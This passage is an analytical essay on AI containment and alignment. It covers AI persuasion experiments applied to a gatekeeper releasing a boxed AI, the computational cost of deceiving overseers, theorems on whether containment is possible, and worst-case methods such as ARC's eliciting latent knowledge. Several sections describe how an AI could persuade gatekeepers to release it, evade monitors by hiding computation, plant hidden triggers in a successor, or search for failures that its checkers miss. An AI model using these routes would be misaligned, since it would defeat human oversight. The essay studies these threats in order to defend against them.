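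McFadzean tried to imagine an argument that would move him, found none, and concluded that he was safe. But he had ruled out only the arguments he could think of. An operator's sincere assurance that nothing could persuade them is therefore poor evidence, and a plan shouldn't rest on it, even if most operators would in fact resist persuasion.

### How persuasive AI models are

Researchers can now have real AI models talk with thousands of people and compare those people with a control group, so they no longer need a human to play the AI.

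*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Their ratings moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. More than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

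In a smaller study, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate either a stranger or GPT-4. Their 2024 preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, covers 820 people, with 150 debates in each condition. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 81.7 per cent higher than in debates between humans. An increase of that size would turn an even chance into about 64 per cent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives the figure as 81.2 per cent for the version published in 2025, which had 900 participants. Without the personal information, GPT-4's lead over humans in the preprint was small enough to be due to chance.

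The larger experiments suggest that knowing the person adds little to a model's persuasiveness, contrary to Salvi's result. Hackenburg's team tried three methods of tailoring arguments to the individual and gained 0.43 points on average, and never more than 1 point. If Salvi's result is the better guide, a gatekeeper who talks to the same AI every day would be easier to persuade.

Models have done better in other comparisons with humans. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested on immigration beat the human persuader, but the human appeared only in a video of up to a minute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave the humans a much better chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues,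 had eight hours of paid research on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some came back for a further eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points out of 100, compared with a neutral chat) |
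|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

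So on this measure AI models are already superhuman persuaders, at least by text and among strangers. The reason seems to be the speed and length of their replies. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The AI seems to have persuaded people by giving them more claims than they could check in time, some of them false, rather than by anything like taking over their minds. A stronger AI might persuade in some other way.

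It is hard to say how much stronger models will be. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.6 points. If that trend held, adding 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power. But differences in later training mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, believed to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points.

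### From an opinion to a commitment

A gatekeeper decides whether to release the AI rather than rating agreement on a scale. Someone whose agreement with the statement "I should release this AI" rises from 0 to 13 points still leaves it locked up. The important question is whether a conversation can make people act, particularly against something they had resolved to do.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures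 came mainly from people who already did. For an AI box, this suggests that a gatekeeper who already half wants to let the AI out is a greater concern than one who thinks release would be a catastrophe.

The size of the effect also seems to depend on what the person has at stake. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61 per cent of people chose a sponsored book after an AI had tried to sell it to them, against 22 per cent in a comparison group. Few people have firm preferences about which of five books to pick. When the team behind the debater experiments asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) involved more money. Some of its 572 participants acted as advisers, and the rest decided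 how they would split a £97 lottery prize with a charity. Talking to ChatGPT or to one of the human advisers made no difference to their decisions. However, ChatGPT was giving advice and had no instructions to persuade them.

The persuasive effects also fade. Five to ten months after the debater experiments, the shift produced by the AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for elections but almost irrelevant for a gatekeeper, because regretting the decision a few days later does not undo the AI's release.

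The same caution applies to the most encouraging result so far. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their support had moved by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points. Stealth failed largely because the subject rarely came up, and 40 per cent of the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned it. A gatekeeper's job, by contrast, is to talk to the AI, and their conversations rarely stray far from whether to release it.

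However, an AI's influence doesn't always grow with repeated conversation. Schoenegger and colleagues, in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), found that people complied less over repeated interactions once they saw that the AI was unreliable. This is evidence against the 1998 argument that an AI that keeps trying must eventually succeed, but only for an AI whose unreliability people notice.

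None of these experiments asked anyone to break a promise. The participants had opinions, mostly mild ones, and lost nothing by changing them. Velez's data weakly suggest that the open conversation moved people with stronger views less, but this depends on the analysis used. A closer test would pay people well to hold a position, warn them that an AI would argue against it, and count how many gave way. That count would matter more than the average change in opinion, since the AI needs only one gatekeeper to give in.

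Such a test would still measure only existing models. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) mention influential theories of communication according to which there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. If those theories are right, greater intelligence would at some point stop making an AI more persuasive, and even a very intelligent AI might be unable to persuade some gatekeepers.

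## The reply that a superhuman adversary still has limits

The gatekeeper's psychology may limit how far an AI can persuade them, but the AI has limits too. One defender of confinement, in an online discussion of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's strategy, complained that too much writing on the subject treats "superhuman" as if it meant all-powerful. However clever an AI is, it is still a computation running on particular machines. Those machines perform a finite number of operations each second, and everything the AI works out uses some of them.

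### What deception costs

A dishonest adviser has a harder task than an honest one because it needs an answer that looks good and also serves a hidden purpose, and there are far fewer of those than there are good answers. It must also predict what its overseers will check and, if they ask how it reached the answer, give an innocent line of reasoning that would have led there. This extra work takes computation, so overseers who know roughly how much the honest task needs can look for the excess. They can also make their checks more elaborate, which raises the minimum computation needed to fool them.

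The same defender of confinement gave a numerical example of this. Suppose overseers notice any unexplained computation above a certain amount, and deceiving them takes at least 2^20 (about a million) times that amount. The AI's chance of deceiving them unnoticed would then be about one in a million.

But a ratio between two amounts of computation is not a probability. If deception really took a million units and overseers noticed anything over one, the AI would have no chance of succeeding. The figure of one in a million makes sense only if the AI is guessing among 2^20 equally likely candidates, only one of which works, and has enough unnoticed computation to try just one. This is like guessing a password of 20 random binary digits on the first attempt.

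That may be a fair description of an AI with no wish to deceive, which is very unlikely to find a secretly harmful answer by accident. But an adversary can improve its odds by learning about its overseers. If it learns enough to halve the number of candidates ten times, its chance rises to about one in 1,000. It may also get more than one try. With one random guess before each of a million audits, it would have about a 61 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, or 95 per cent if it never repeated a failed guess.

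The overseers also need to know how much computation the honest task takes. A critic in the same discussion asked how the overseers could estimate this for an AI that invents its own methods, since they could not simply ask the AI. If it found a method ten times as fast as the best one they knew, it could do the honest work with a tenth of the expected computation and use the rest for something else. An AI also has nothing to disguise if it harms people by doing exactly what they asked in a way that nobody thought to forbid.

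The number therefore fails, but the point behind it survives. Deception has a cost, and researchers can try to measure it.

### Limits that nobody has proved

The estimate also assumes that the overseers can't be deceived with less computation. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has great trouble proving such claims. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow acknowledged this in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Because researchers lack the tools to prove strong lower limits on the computation a problem requires, they assume that certain problems are hard and work out what follows. Fortnow's examples of these assumptions included the unique games conjecture and the strong exponential-time hypothesis. He said nobody could be completely confident in them, but he didn't expect computer scientists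 to disprove them soon.

In October 2026, AI systems proved the unique games conjecture and disproved the strong exponential-time hypothesis. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the unique games proof among OpenAI's solutions to 372 major open problems. The weaker exponential-time hypothesis also turned out to be false.

The weaker hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that gives a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and requires at least one of them to have its named value. The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. With n variables there are 2^n possible settings, and the hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm replaces the fixed c with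 a quantity proportional to log log n / √(log n). That quantity eventually falls below any fixed c as n grows, so the hypothesis fails. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, found by an internal Claude model.

A planner who had treated the hypothesis as a limit on every possible adversary would have relied on a limit that didn't exist. But very little changed in practice. If we leave out the unknown constant and use natural logarithms, the new quantity is still about 0.7 at a million variables and reaches 0.5 only at around 10^32 variables. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods people already use on practical 3-SAT problems. The algorithm also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour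 of a list of cities.

The episode shows why it matters which kind of hardness a planner relies on. Worst-case complexity is the time a method needs on the hardest problem of a given size, while average-case complexity is the time it needs on typical ones, which can be much shorter. P versus NP, the best-known open question in the field, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) points out that the answer could be yes because of an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or no even though existing programs work well on the problems people care about. A defender who relies on a problem being hard therefore needs it to be hard nearly every time, since an attacker may need only one easy case.

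Limits are easier to measure than to prove. By Fortnow's account, the OpenAI system that solved 372 major problems failed on more than 90 per cent of those it was given. So a system can far exceed human mathematicians in output and still fail most of the time. But this result describes one system in October 2026, and such results go out of date quickly. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and says he failed to imagine that within five years it would be finding the proofs itself.

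### A theorem against containment

At the opposite extreme from the one-in-a-million estimate, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue mathematically in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They base their argument on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever.

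Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would run forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run forever, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

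Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from stopping to harming:

1. Suppose someone has a procedure, Harm, that always finishes and always says correctly whether a program will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. T can't harm anyone while it is isolated, so HaltHarm does harm if T stops and otherwise does none.
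4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm can't exist.

For example, T could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists. To classify this version of HaltHarm correctly, Harm would have to determine whether the conjecture is true.

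The paper extends its argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program on any input and can harm humans. The paper concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on the paper's definition of containment, which requires a strategy to stop the machine when it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. Without the second requirement, blocking everything would suffice. The theorem doesn't rule out a more useful strategy that approves only programs it can prove harmless and refuses the rest. This strategy would refuse the Goldbach program until someone settled the conjecture. It is conservative in the strict sense, because its only mistakes would be refusals of harmless programs.

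Later results fit this reading. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is about the harmless programs that a fixed set of rules must fail to certify. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no finite verifier can recognise every case that complies with a policy once the cases become complex enough. It suggests checking individual cases instead of describing all the acceptable ones.

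*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes the same distinction. It points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. It traces the core of the argument that superintelligence can't be contained to Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 proof that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Engineers have still predicted the behaviour of particular programs since then. The response adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. People could also in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they choose what to work on for reasons.

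CSER is right about the theorem, but its reply is less useful in practice. It says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This is reassuring about ordinary engineers, but an adversary might make that effort. Developers also train today's large models rather than writing them line by line, so they don't have code that they laid out for inspection. The response grants that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, which it calls a great potential source of risk.

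One of the paper's own examples shows how far people can get in deciding whether particular programs stop. The example concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of instructions. Among machines with tables of a given size, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 machines with five states, the settings that select the next instruction, were still unsolved. Mathematicians believed that these machines never stop but hadn't proved it.

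Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, settled all of them by establishing whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops. They used programs that each handled a large family of machines, and wrote individual proofs for the last 13. One of those 13 starts to repeat itself only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have discovered the repetition by watching the machine run. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof, confirmed the whole result.

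These machines are far simpler than any AI, and the success may not extend much further. Blanchard and colleagues believe some six-state machines pose hard mathematical problems. For machines with 748 states, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle every case. Still, the 181 million verdicts were correct even though no general procedure exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues came closer to this view over time. Their preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), called containment impossible in principle, while the published abstract limits the claim to "total containment". The published version also explains that many individual programs remain predictable despite the halting problem, and it allows for approximate methods with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. The Max Planck Society's publicity was less careful. Its headline, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent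 machines*, claims a general failure of control, although the article says only that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm.

The theorem limits a superintelligence as well as its overseers. Neither can solve the halting problem, so there are programs whose behaviour the superintelligence can't foresee. More computing power wouldn't remove this limit. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* notes that even an imaginary machine that could solve the ordinary halting problem could not solve the halting problem for machines like itself.

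Overseers can also check some of the AI's work without being as clever as it is. Anthropic's researchers used Lean, another proof assistant, to formalise the Claude model's result on 3-SAT, so someone who distrusted the model completely could still accept the theorem. This works only for claims that people can state precisely, which rules out "this business plan is harmless".

### Worst-case inputs and worst-case complexity

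Turing's result doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it needs unlimited memory. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory and no outside input has 2^1000 possible states, so within that many steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A checker could in principle run the machine for that long to find out which, but 2^1000 is about 10^301, so the check would take far too long to be practical.

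*The Alignment Trap* considers policies, which are rules that assign an output to every input, and proves that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. This means that one counterexample is enough to show that a policy is unsafe, but nobody knows a method of confirming safety that is fast in every case. The proof turns any logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true for every setting of its variables. If P and NP differ, as Fortnow and most of his colleagues believe, no method is fast for all formulas, so none is fast for all policies. The proof doesn't show that a company's actual system is one of the hard policies to check.

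The paper anticipates this objection and accepts that computer scientists often ignore a bad worst case. For example, Quicksort, a popular method of sorting lists, usually needs a few tens of millions of steps to sort a million items but can need around a trillion. The paper argues against ignoring the worst case for advanced AI, because a capable AI with the wrong goals would seek out rare failures, and a single one might kill everyone. Such an AI might also hide its goals during testing, or create situations unlike any in its training.

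These are good reasons to demand that an AI be safe on every input, including inputs an adversary would choose. But worst-case complexity in the theorem concerns the policy that is hardest to check, and the builder normally chooses the policy, not the adversary. A program that prints the same harmless sentence whatever anyone types is safe on every input, and a checker can confirm this quickly. So a planner can insist on safety on every input without accepting that it will be as hard to check as the theorem's worst case.

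The argument would hold if the adversary also designed the policy. The paper also proves that a designer can build a policy with a hidden trigger that is as hard to find as a good encryption scheme is to break. An AI that designed its own successor might do this. Its owners could still decline to run a successor they couldn't check, though they would lose whatever it could have done for them.

*The Alignment Trap* also says that its result covers realistic safety standards, such as one error in a billion, for any sufficiently complex system. Its formula implies the opposite, because the error rate below which the barrier fully applies shrinks roughly as 2^−m, where m measures the system's complexity. At m = 100, that threshold is around 10^−30, far below one in a billion.

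Random testing can show that an AI's error rate is below one in a billion, with 99 per cent confidence, if about 4.6 billion tests produce no errors. The paper's hypothetical AI makes 1,000 decisions a second, and at that speed the tests would take 53 days. But the result would apply after testing only if the AI met the same kinds of input and behaved as it had during the tests, and an adversary could violate both conditions. The paper's informal remarks about adversaries are therefore more worrying than its complexity theorems.

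The paper also claims that safe policies have "measure zero", so that a random choice would have no chance of finding one. Its experiment doesn't support this, since 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372 per cent) met a hazard limit of 1 per cent. Safe policies were therefore rare under a fairly loose standard, but developers don't choose policies at random.

### What intelligence alone can achieve

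People who argue that a smarter-than-human AI can always escape still accept some limits. They agree that no intelligence can overturn a valid proof, and they doubt that anything can travel between galaxies much faster than light. Besides physics, some of them point out that the sky looks empty, whereas if such travel were possible, some civilisation would probably have spread everywhere by now. Critics reply that the sky would look just as empty if fast travel were possible but life were extremely rare. Even so, the limit on speed is about as safe as any that a planner could rely on.

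Limits that come from people's descriptions of machines are much less secure. A proof that a program never changes a given part of memory assumes that the memory chips behave as their designers describe. Security researchers have found that on some chips, activity in one group of memory cells can change the contents of neighbouring cells. The proof is still valid, but only for a simpler chip than the one in the computer. This bears out part of the worry about hardware that Yudkowsky raised in 1998. Since humans found this gap between description and machine, a planner should expect a cleverer adversary to find others, though nobody can say how many exist or whether any given one would be useful.

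It is also risky to call something impossible just because nobody has built it. Some algae are in effect solar-powered factories, not much more than a thousandth of a millimetre across, that copy themselves within hours, so physics allows such things. Their existence doesn't show that an AI could design a new kind by thought alone. Evolution produced these algae through an immense number of real-world trials, and a designer whose predictions are imperfect needs trials too. Trials take time and materials, and people may notice them. The need for trials may be the most useful limit for a planner, because it applies even to an AI that thinks extremely fast, but it doesn't protect against plans that need no trials.

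Some of the disagreement can be tested. Researchers could ask models of increasing ability to deceive weaker checkers, and record how much extra computation the deception takes. If stricter checks kept increasing that computation, and weak checkers kept catching strong models, people who think escape is inevitable should become less sure. They should also become less sure if someone proved an important safety property of a full-sized trained model, on assumptions that held up on real hardware. If the extra computation shrank towards nothing as models improved, the realists would have to give up their best argument. The realists should also lose confidence if AI systems keep overturning assumed limits, especially with methods that work in practice. The 3-SAT algorithm so far does not.

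## Assuming the worst as a method in alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and they often assume that whatever can go wrong will. A common reply is that their scenarios are far-fetched. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris noticed that he had been confusing two reasons for assuming the worst. He wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* to distinguish these two and several others, because that objection is serious for some of them and irrelevant to the rest.

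### Random picks and searches

One reason to assume the worst is that something is searching for the outcome the planner wants to avoid. In Shlegeris's example, a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, proposes actions while ten smart people check them for hidden traps. Suppose one possible action in 1,000 is disastrous in a way the checkers would miss. If the AI picked an action at random, the chance of disaster would be 0.1 per cent. If it instead searches 10,000 randomly drawn actions for a disastrous one, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 per cent. The rarity of disastrous actions is therefore reassuring only if the AI picks at random.

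Safeguards that remove some of the dangerous actions also do much less good against a search.

| Disastrous actions remaining | Chance of disaster from a random pick | Chance of disaster from a search of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1% |

Removing nine out of ten disasters cuts the risk from a random pick by nine-tenths, but the risk from the search by little more than a third. This supports Shlegeris's view that blocking some but not all of a misaligned AI's strategies achieves little. He thinks planners in this position need a system they can strongly argue is infallible. Given the last row, that standard seems slightly too strict, since every search is finite and a good enough defence can withstand a small one. But planners rarely know how large the search will be, and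 an AI that understands its checkers doesn't need to search at random.

Another reason to assume the worst is that most of the models training could produce may be misaligned, even though nobody is choosing among them with ill intent. Developers train models by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce its errors. If half the models it might find were aligned, developers would have a 50 per cent chance of getting an aligned one. Some researchers argue that training has more ways to produce a model that merely pretends to share its developers' goals than one that does share them. Resolving disagreement over this claim requires evidence about the proportion of each kind.

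Shlegeris had confused this reason with the one about searches. Even one disastrous option is dangerous when facing a determined search, but the danger in training depends on how common bad models are, because a model that training never produces can't harm anyone.

### Unlikely, but worth guarding against

Researchers may also want a solution that needs few assumptions, as cryptographers do when they assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. Some alignment researchers, for example, expect to have tools for examining a model's inner workings but assume they won't when they design training methods, so that the methods don't depend on those tools.

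One reader of Shlegeris's post added that the worst case is often much easier to think about than realistic cases. Another expected most worst-case assumptions to make the alignment problem impossible. Both could be right, because the plan whose worst outcome is least bad may be easy to find, yet that outcome may still be unacceptable.

Unlikely failures can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data, but he thinks there are probably 100 other scenarios about as plausible. If they are independent and each has a 1 per cent chance, at least one will probably happen. A software engineer who commented on the post had the same problem at a mortgage company whose app relied on a dozen outside services. If each service works 95 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all twelve work only 54 per cent of the time.

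Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, suggested the last reason on the list, which is that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. A forecast that seems pessimistic to the planner may therefore be about right.

### Where effort counts most

Shlegeris's remaining reason is that work may do the most good in scenarios that are worse than the researcher expects. He supposes that the chance of success, p, follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

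p = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here x is the progress researchers have made minus the difficulty of the problem. The slope of the curve, p(1 − p), is the value of a little extra progress. At a 50 per cent chance of success it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while at 1 or 99 per cent it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Extra progress is therefore worth about 25 times as much at 50 per cent as at either extreme.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that alignment is easy, with success 99 per cent likely, and a 10 per cent chance that it is hard, with success 50 per cent likely. If the value of progress in each scenario is the chance of success times the chance of failure, weighted by the scenario's probability, then progress that helps only in the hard scenario is worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and progress that helps only in the easy one is worth 0.9 × 0.0099 = 0.0089. Work on the hard scenario is more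 valuable unless that scenario's probability is below about 4 per cent. This is a reason to plan for moderately bad scenarios, but not for the very worst ones, where success is so unlikely that the work is nearly wasted.

For someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain, the same reasoning favours working on scenarios that are better than they expect, where their work can make more difference. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017. A security expert declines to advise a careless drone company. She puts the odds at 1,000,000 to 1 against the company producing secure software. Her advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but this would add only 0.0004 percentage points to the chance of success. If the company had started with a 15 per cent chance, the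 same fivefold improvement in the odds would have raised it to about 47 per cent.

The curve shows the value of each unit of progress but doesn't account for how hard that progress is to make. One of Shlegeris's readers pointed out that progress may be easier in some scenarios than in others, and that if everyone else is working on the 50 per cent scenarios, a newcomer may do more good elsewhere.

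### How to answer "that is far-fetched"

Shlegeris gives a different answer for each reason except over-optimism, for which the table supplies one in the same spirit.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| Something is searching for failures | Such actions are rare, but the AI is looking for them. Show me that nothing is searching, or that there is nothing it could find. |
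| Most of the possibilities are bad | I disagree. Let's work out how common the bad ones are. |
| The solution should need few assumptions | Perhaps, but a solution would work in milder cases too. Show me that my assumption makes the problem impossible. |
| Effort counts most in worse scenarios | I agree that it's worse than we should expect, but work on it does more good. |
| Many unlikely failures add up | This one probably won't happen, but there are many like it, and dealing with them all is worth some people's time. |
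| Planners are too optimistic | It looks that way from inside the plan. Compare how similar plans turned out. |

Mary Phuong, another researcher, suggested reducing the list to two questions: when should people expect things to go badly, and when should they concentrate on the cases where they do? A search for failures, a majority of bad possibilities and a habit of over-optimism are reasons to expect bad outcomes. Someone who expects things to go well may still concentrate on bad cases in order to make few assumptions or to make their effort count. The accumulation of unlikely failures bears on both questions, because each failure is improbable but the chance that at least one occurs may not be small.

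In a published review, one reviewer called the post "relatively banal" and said it lacked a clear through-line and listed verbal responses without explaining the deep differences between the arguments. Another reviewer said the post had convinced them that they'd been muddled about the subject. The complaint about structure is fair, because over-optimism gets a single sentence. But the responses are the most useful part of the post, because in most of them the speaker tells the critic what evidence would change the speaker's mind. Phuong's questions supply much of the missing through-line, and they match the difference between predicting that an AI will escape and designing a box as though it will.

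### Builders and breakers

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, turned the search for a solution with few assumptions into a working method. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI controls the building's machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

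Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The AI's prediction model must represent the tampering to predict the video correctly. The researchers want to add a "reporter" to the model, a part that answers questions, and train the reporter to give truthful answers about whether the diamond is still there.

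"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the research as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a case in which the method might produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can argue that the case is inconsistent, or that training would still produce an honest reporter. If neither argument works, the builder has to propose another method.

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, and hoping that its honesty carries over to hard ones. The breaker points out that this could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" puts what the model represents into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and outputs that. People are right about the easy cases, so both reporters give the same answers there and training doesn't favour either one. When a fake diamond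 fools the camera, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who label the easy cases make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Next, the builder has one person operate the vault and try to fool the others, and trains the reporter on the operator's account. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would now give wrong answers in training. But the breaker can describe a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100. That reporter would do well in training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

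The builder proposes AI assistants that help people learn the physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent may learn things with less computation than any scientific process would need to explain them to people. This possibility defeats the proposal because the method is allowed only slightly more computation than training the AI without it. The builder then suggests that people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. The breaker answers that the best model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond", so people couldn't use it to answer the question.

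The breaker's cases only have to be possible. Christiano and colleagues assume, for instance, that the AI reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. They accept that real models will be messier, but a method still counts as failed if it wouldn't work on a model like this. The breaker's case must also be one where the AI understands the question, gives a clearly false answer, and knows the answer is false. Without these limits, the breaker could always win by choosing questions that have no clear answer.

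ARC presented the report as part of a plan for "solving alignment in the worst case". Christiano and colleagues worried that a method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another. They also thought the worst case might be quicker to study, because they could test ideas on simple imaginary examples without waiting for experiments.

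The drawback is that the game rules out methods that would probably work. Many independent cameras watching one another might protect the diamond well enough, but the researchers didn't want to rely on something that would, at best, happen to work. A win for the breaker also doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator. Gradient descent isn't aimed at producing one, and Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter it would find. By Shlegeris's distinction, a forecast would need to include how often training produces each kind of reporter.

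### What came of the programme

Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least understand much better what made it difficult. ARC still has no solution, and its work has changed a good deal. In a 2026 account of its research, ARC describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe by analysing the numbers inside it, without waiting for one to occur in tests. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

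In making these estimates, ARC never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. It illustrates this rule with the whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 530 score +1 and 470 score −1. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 60/1,000, or 0.06. ARC's method starts by assuming that the scores balance out and are unrelated, so the 1,000 results don't change its estimate for the remaining numbers. It therefore estimates the average as 60 divided by about a billion, which is almost zero. The method would do badly if the scores had a hidden pattern. ARC responds that any such pattern has an explanation, which researchers could find and add to the estimate.

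ARC applies this caution to the model but not to the world around it, which turns Shlegeris's distinction into a rule about which evidence to trust. It is willing to use samples to learn what people ask a chatbot. Its reason is that gradient descent has shaped the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the outside world that way.

ARC has also relaxed its worst-case assumptions. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a finished model were that unreadable, analysing it would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch the model throughout training and record its structure as it forms. This change is a reasonable use of the method, since researchers can learn from a worst case that nobody can solve what further information or protection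 they need. One of ARC's best results so far is a way of estimating the average output of a simple type of neural network more efficiently than by sampling, but its accuracy is an average over networks with random settings. Work on a related idea, detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold because nobody has stated the idea precisely.

ARC's list of recent work includes one researcher's view that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since they first joined as an intern in 2022, and a former researcher's essays on the remaining obstacles. Paul Christiano, the 2021 report's first author, returned as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and calls ARC's approach the most promising single "backup plan" if they do. He gives ARC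 about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

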